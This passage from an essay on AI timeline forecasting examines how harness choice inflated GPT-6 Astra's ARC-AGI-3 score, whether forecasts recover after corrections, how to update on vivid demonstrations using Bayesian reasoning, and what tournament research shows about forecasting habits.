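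OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, reported both that score and one of 62.7%. The same model produced both scores with different harnesses, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

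| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest without the adapter. In the standard harness, its score mostly rose with effort, but was twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Even this more comparable score therefore depends on the settings in ways that are hard to predict.

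After the launch, many reports compared the new model's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores came from different harnesses, and only Sol's came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison and acknowledged that the site's launch story had made the same mistake. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 percentage points rather than 92.

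A fair comparison with the adapter would also use a higher score for Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of a harness with similar features. If those features tripled Sol's score of 7.8%, it would rise to about 23%. By this rough estimate, Astra's gain would be about 77 points.

Coverage varied from the first day. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower score first on the day of the launch, and Willison mentioned both scores on his blog. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published weeks later, presented 99.9% as the headline score and explained the harness further down. EconoTimes (2026) was still explaining the difference between the scores on 28 October.

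Both 62.7% and 99.9% are legitimate scores. ARC Prize uses the standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass the test that way. But the 99.9% also matters to forecasters who want to know what AI systems can do now because, as TNW notes, any developer can use the features behind it. Those features also seem to help with unfamiliar games, unlike a harness The Decoder described in March, which was built by hand for one game. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on a game it had not seen.

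TNW reports, however, that Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, clear every level. Readers who took Astra's 99.9% as a measure of its lead over other models were therefore crediting the model with what its harness contributed.

Progress under the standard conditions was still very fast. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, traced the best scores from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for Sol, which was released about three months after GPT-5.5. Opus 5 then reached 30.2% and Astra 62.7%, and the whole rise happened within six months.

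The scoring rule could make such a rise look steeper than the underlying improvement. The score on each level is the ratio of human moves to model moves, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many moves as the human benchmark scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%, so a fivefold gain in efficiency raises the score 25-fold. This probably explains little of Astra's gain, because ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Most of the gain presumably came from games that earlier models had failed to understand.

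It is less clear how much this should shorten an AGI timeline. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in ability but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, since the games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite goals. Broader measures differed on the size of the advance. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Astra led Epoch AI's index, while the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as Sol.

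Some people claimed much more than the results supported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model. Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the critic Gary Marcus as replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

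Of the three stories, only Astra's includes a known change of forecast. According to Pixel Magazine, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, brought his AGI date forward after the launch and said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected. The magazine did not give the new date. Chollet had good grounds for some change. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* recounts that when the test came out, before he knew how scores would change, he said that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI. After the launch he posted a score of 66%, which slightly misstates the standard figure, so the 99.9% headline probably didn't mislead him.

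In July, Alberto had extrapolated the trend in scores and concluded that models would master the test by the end of the year. A forecaster who believed this would have been only mildly surprised in September and could reasonably have changed her forecast less.

Forecasters on Metaculus evidently did not rush to earlier dates immediately after Astra's launch. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Metaculus's median date for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September, the day after the launch. In late July, the median on the strict question had been October 2032. If the reader meant the same question, the median had moved four months later despite Opus 5 and Astra, though one day is too short to judge the response to Astra.

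### Whether corrections bring forecasts back

Some critics of AI forecasting say that people shorten their timelines after a striking result and never lengthen them when caveats emerge. One example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. When it beat professional players in early 2019, many people thought AI had mastered the game. But AlphaStar could click faster and more precisely than any person, and once DeepMind restricted this, it was no longer better than the best players. The critics say people counted the victory as progress towards AGI and did not adjust for the caveat.

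The example illustrates a real danger, but nobody recorded the forecasts that supposedly stayed the same. They should not have returned fully to their earlier values anyway, because the restricted AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of the game's rated human players.

The same applies to the engineer at 30% for AGI by 2030. Suppose a headline justifies 50% if it is accurate, but only 39% if it exaggerates a genuine advance. If she moves to 50% and then learns of the exaggeration, she should come down 11 points to 39%, rather than return to 30%. If she had expected half of such headlines to need correcting, she should have moved only to 44.5%, halfway between 39% and 50%. A correction would then lower her forecast by 5.5 points, and confirmation would raise it by 5.5. A small reversal can therefore mean that a forecaster largely ignored the correction or had allowed for it from the start.

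A forecaster can respond to a correction only if she sees it. Doubts about Moltbook reached major news organisations within about two weeks of its launch, and *Fortune* published Chilson and Frazier's objections nine days after Shumer's essay. The qualification to the Astra claim appeared the same day as the claim, but many reports left it out or put it lower down. Nobody seems to have counted how many people who saw the original claims also saw the corrections, so the number who missed them is unknown.

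Some corrections are hard to notice. TNW reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The stated rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Readers who saw the lower rate had no reason to check the page again.

Forecasts can move in both directions. The forecast on Metaculus' strict question reversed after Gato, and timelines lengthened in 2025, so it is too strong to say that people never revise their forecasts back. Neither change followed the correction of a particular claim, however.

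Self-driving cars provide another test, but people remember the forecasts differently. Some remember that around 2016 almost everyone expected truck drivers to lose their jobs within a few years, and say that AI enthusiasts never learned from the disappointment. Others remember that most researchers they knew were cautious all along. Investors, at least, changed their minds. Analysts valued Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, at $175 billion in 2018, but investors in a later funding round valued it at about $30 billion. In 2016, one researcher gave a 60% chance that self-driving taxis would operate in about ten large American cities by mid-2023. He was too optimistic, but because he had written the forecast down and bet on it, he could judge his error without relying on memory.

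## Telling overreaction from a justified change, and weighing one's own encounter

Few of the people who changed their AI timelines between 2020 and 2026 left as clear a record as the researcher who bet on self-driving taxis, and the systems they were forecasting have not arrived. Outsiders can still form a view of whether a change was an overreaction by asking five questions about it:

- Did the forecast later move back without new evidence?
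- Did measured AI capability leave its earlier trend around the time of the change?
- Did the same people change their minds, or did different people answer?
- Do the reasons people gave cite data or impressions?
- Have later events borne out the new forecast?

Overreaction is the most likely explanation when people changed their forecasts because of impressions while capability stayed on trend, then gradually returned to their earlier forecasts for no apparent reason while events went the other way. If different people answered each time, the forecasts may have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

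| Episode | Moved back? | Capability off trend? | Same people? | Reasons given | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus weak question, 2020–22 | Yes after GPT-3, hardly after Gato | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed, from the few who explained | Unknown |
| Surveys of researchers, 2022–23 | No, earlier again in 2024 | Little sign of it, since GPT-4 was near the long-run trend | Mostly different | Unknown for nearly all | The 2022 milestone dates were too late, the rest is unknown |
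| Longer forecasts, 2025 | Yes, but after new data | No | Yes for named forecasters, unknown on Metaculus | Data from some forecasters, impressions in much of the press | Progress has been faster than many expected |
| Shorter forecasts, early 2026 | No, earlier again by November | Not on public measures by summer | Yes, among those who updated | Mostly data, partly impressions | So far, but the forecast dates lie ahead |
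| Viral stories and scores, 2026 | Unknown | Very fast gains on one test, broader measures disagree | One known case | A test score, in that case | Too early to know |

The rise of the Metaculus median to 2047 comes closest to a clear overreaction, because it happened during a year of steady research and then reversed. But even in this case, nobody has checked whether the same people were forecasting throughout.

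### Why one answer is not enough

Even a forecaster who reasons perfectly sometimes reverses herself. In August 2020, the Metaculus median implied a 50% chance that weak AGI would arrive by August 2032. That chance had fallen to roughly 25% by October 2021 and was back at about 50% in April 2022. Under conservation of expected evidence, an ideal forecaster at 50% can fall to 25% at most two-thirds of the time. From 25%, she can return to 50% at most half the time, and she reaches that limit only if she ends at 0% in all other cases. She can therefore make the whole round trip in up to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of cases without any mistake.

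That limit applies to the entire life of a question, whereas the Metaculus median made the trip in 20 months. The economists Augenblick and Rabin proposed a measure in 2017 that helps to judge this speed. It is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. For an ideal forecaster who starts at probability p, the sum should average p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known, which is 0.25 for a start at 50%. The round trip added 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, half of that average, and left forecasters as uncertain as they were at the start. This suggests too much movement but doesn't prove it, since 0.25 is only an average and the group of forecasters was changing.

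Capability that stays on trend can also give people a reason to change their forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would keep its faster pace since 2024 or return to the older one, so his forecasts often landed halfway between. Suppose the engineer has the same doubt. She thinks AGI is eight doublings of the time horizon away, and that doublings every four months and every seven months are equally likely. Her expected wait is 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 56 = 44 months. If several launches on the fast trend raise her confidence in it to 80%, the wait falls to 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 56 ≈ 37 months. A critic who saw that the trend had not changed might wrongly accuse her of overreacting.

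The answer also depends on which measure the critic uses. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared estimates based on METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the figure in AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly since June than the estimates predicted. A forecaster who looked only at METR's assessment of Anthropic that month would have concluded that AI progress was speeding up, even though OpenAI's internal tasks alone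 suggested that it was falling behind expectations.

Asking the same people twice shows whether they changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, to rate how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. The average rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

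Most of the panel therefore ended up close to where it had started, despite the disappointment over GPT-5 and the winter's excitement about coding agents. But one level separates electricity from agriculture, so panelists could move by less than a level and still have really changed their minds. The institute also did not repeat the question in between, so the comparison would miss anyone who became gloomy in the autumn and recovered by spring.

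Dated forecasts from a single person can fill some of these gaps. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Daniel Kokotajlo's. His median was 2027 in December 2022, still 2027 in January 2025, and 2028 a month later. The launch of GPT-4 and the public alarm of 2023 evidently did not move his median year for long, if at all. These forecasts are not perfectly comparable, because one was about automating remote jobs and others were about AGI.

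Stated reasons are hard to trust, since people who have been impressed may look for supporting data afterwards. Some data can't be checked, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the METR assessment behind the shorter timelines of November 2026. Ajeya Cotra was alarmed by what the assessment implied but still wanted "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Impressions can also be informative, as when Barnett's encounter with ChatGPT corrected his view of long reasoning.

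Later events are the most direct test of whether a change in forecast was justified, but they come late and depend partly on luck. In March 2023, Leong reported that Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in a little over two years, and The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. Both dates have passed, and the question was still open in July 2026. A well-calibrated median should be too early half the time, so these misses don't show that the forecasters were careless. A good record can also mislead. Alexander found that the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been wrong about only one of the milestones due by the time he wrote, AI beating people at *Angry Birds*. Respondents to the same organisers' 2022 survey expected much slower progress than occurred.

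### Forecasts that were too slow

If a forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress, an encounter that moves it further than the evidence warrants may still bring it closer to the truth. There is good evidence that many AI forecasts have underestimated that pace.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and shorter-term questions about technology. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on four AI outcomes that are now known, three of them test scores and the fourth a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, a 2.3% chance. The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide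 from the air, so they did not underestimate every technology.

The institute found the same problem when it surveyed a newer panel in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader replied that this result exaggerated the advance. The set had only 15 problems, and the previous leading models had solved one each but three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to five.

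The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon also look slow. In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the best model to manage tasks of about 3.5 hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the expected increase had happened with more than seven months left in the year.

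Todd compared many forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but still predicted that AI would solve only 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

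Forecasters do not always underestimate test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which they expected a higher score than any model achieved, though it says this could be chance. It also argues that people with long AGI timelines need not expect slow progress on benchmarks. They may think, as Naam does, that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Underestimating test scores is therefore a reason to suspect that one's AGI date is too late, but it does not show by how much.

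A forecaster also can't learn from a vivid encounter how far her forecast should move. Suppose the public evidence supports a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, and the engineer is at 30% because she has not kept up with it. An evening with a coding agent takes her to 50%, so she goes from ten points too low to ten points too high. If the evening had taken her to 42%, her forecast would have improved, but only by luck, because the repair of one program gave her no way of knowing how far behind the evidence she was.

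A forecaster would do better to compare her old predictions with what happened and correct the forecast directly. Todd found two errors this way. He had given too little weight to the faster trend, and he had misjudged low test scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both. After such a correction, a forecaster can consider a new encounter separately.

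### Before, during and after an encounter

On Monday, the day before she tried the agent, the engineer could have listed several things it might do and written a probability beside each, perhaps 80% for repairing a routine fault and 15% for redesigning part of her program without help. She would then have known on Wednesday how surprised to be. Without such notes, she might misremember her expectations as lower than they were. Lifland and colleagues could measure their own surprise in November 2026 because they had published detailed forecasts in August.

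She also needs a fair sample of tasks. If she tries whatever comes to mind, she will probably choose something she has just struggled with or seen someone praise. She could draw 20 tasks at random from a list of everything she did last month, including work other than programming. She should run each task more than once, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. She should also count every failure, including apparent successes she later had to repair.

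One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. If the agent completes 14 of the 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 46% to 88%. That range is wide, but it rules out an agent that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The list becomes more useful when the next model comes out, because she can give it the same tasks and measure the improvement. Her timeline depends mostly on how fast agents are improving, which a single test doesn't measure.

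Once she has a result, she should ask whether her forecast already implied it. If she expected AGI by 2032, she must also have expected agents to become good at repairing programs well before then, so a repair in 2026 might be what she had predicted. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz asked people who had abruptly shortened their timelines what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace of development.

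Imagining the opposite result also helps. Some researchers at AI companies expect AI to take over their companies' coding by 2029. To decide how much weight to give this expectation, the AI Futures Project imagined that nobody at those companies shared it. That would have been a good reason to doubt the date, so the researchers' expectation must count as evidence for it, though the group considered it far from conclusive.

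The engineer should then wait before revising her forecast. Two weeks is a reasonable delay because the change of mood after using ChatGPT had disappeared by then in Noy and Zhang's experiment, though nobody has tested which delay works best for forecasts. On the day of the encounter, she should write down what the agent did, including its failures, because she may later remember only the striking parts. Waiting can do harm when the news is real and a decision depends on it, so in that case she can revise at once, mark the new figure as provisional and review it two weeks later.

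Finally, she should revise on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, whether or not anything has happened. If she revises only after launches, she will never record what she learned from the months without one. The AI Futures Project intends to publish regular updates. In the August 2026 edition, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had hardly changed. A group that wrote only when it had news might never have published that result. Even forecasters with a schedule don't always keep to it. That edition came out later than planned because of other work, and the next update followed METR's assessment by five days.

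### Two readings of one demonstration

Suppose the engineer gives a 30% chance to short timelines, meaning AGI by 2030, and 70% to long ones. She is about to watch an agent build a small app from a description. She thinks it would succeed with probability 0.9 if timelines are short and 0.8 if they are long, since agents could be good at building small apps even if AGI is decades away. Her overall probability of success is:

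0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83

The agent succeeds, so her probability of short timelines becomes the share of that 0.83 that comes from short timelines, or 0.27 ÷ 0.83 = 32.5%. The impressive demonstration raises her forecast by only two and a half points because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125.

Now suppose that, in her excitement, she treats the success as three times as likely under short timelines as under long ones, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The calculation becomes 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21), and her forecast rises to 56%. She applied the same rule correctly both times, and the forecasts differ only because she changed her estimate of how often agents would build such an app if AGI were still far off. While she watches the app appear, she may find it hard to imagine that AGI is still far off, even though it could be.

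Her notes from before the demonstration can reveal the error. If she gave success an 83% chance, then moving to 56% after a success means she would have had to move to (30 − 0.83 × 56.25) ÷ 0.17 = −98% after a failure, which is impossible. A result she expected with probability P can raise a forecast of 30% to at most 30% ÷ P, which is 36% when P is 83%. The repair she saw on Tuesday could justify Wednesday's 50% only if on Monday she had given it a chance of 60% or less.

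With her original estimates, a failed demonstration would have lowered her forecast to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.14) = 18%, a change about five times as large as the rise after a success. She would have learned even less from a success if a company had chosen the demonstration because it was sure to work, since a company would do that whether AGI is near or far.

The weak point of this calculation is that the engineer has to judge both 0.9 and 0.8 herself, because nobody can observe how agents perform in many worlds with different AGI dates. She can still check how much her forecast depends on them. If she would accept anything from 0.6 to 0.85 for the long-timelines case, her forecast after a success should lie between 31% and 39%, well below 56%.

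### How well researchers have tested these habits

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 of its forecasters on 481 questions about world politics. The typical revision was 20 percentage points, as large as the engineer's. Superforecasters revised by 11 points on average and submitted about five forecasts per question, compared with two for the others.

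People who made small, frequent revisions were the most accurate, with an average error score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent revisions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. An earlier analysis, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), also lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy.

Smaller revisions would not necessarily have improved the engineer's forecast. Atanasov and colleagues warn against assuming so, because the people who made small revisions had better forecasts from the start and had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. Yet by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the average forecaster moved around too much.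 These findings can both be true if people swing too far on some days and still end up short of where the evidence points.

The evidence that training helps is stronger. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to receive roughly an hour of instruction in using past frequencies, combining sources and responding to new information. This improved accuracy by about 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller revisions, though they were never told to. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the benefit, with a wide interval from 9% to 55%.

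The tournament gives some support for revising forecasts on fixed dates, since forecasters who revised often improved as a question went on. But those who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, so a quarterly review is unlikely to help someone who only confirms the old figure. Frequent revision also helped less among superforecasters, who already revised often.

Repeating tests and comparing notes should also help by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. A 2021 study by Satopää and colleagues, summarised in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, found that most known ways of improving forecasts work by reducing noise, and that working in teams reduced it more than training did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. The engineer could therefore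 compare her estimate with other people's, preferably before they have all discussed the same demonstration.

None of these studies tested the habits on AI timelines. Half the questions in the intelligence tournament lasted 81 days or less, so forecasters soon learned how they had done, while someone forecasting AGI may wait decades. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not hold where sudden large shifts are common, as in drug trials, and AI launches may sometimes cause such shifts. Writing down expectations, drawing tasks from a list and waiting two weeks are sensible precautions, but researchers have not measured their effect on any long-range AI forecast.

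The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did include questions about AI, but it did not test these habits either. It found no reliable connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.
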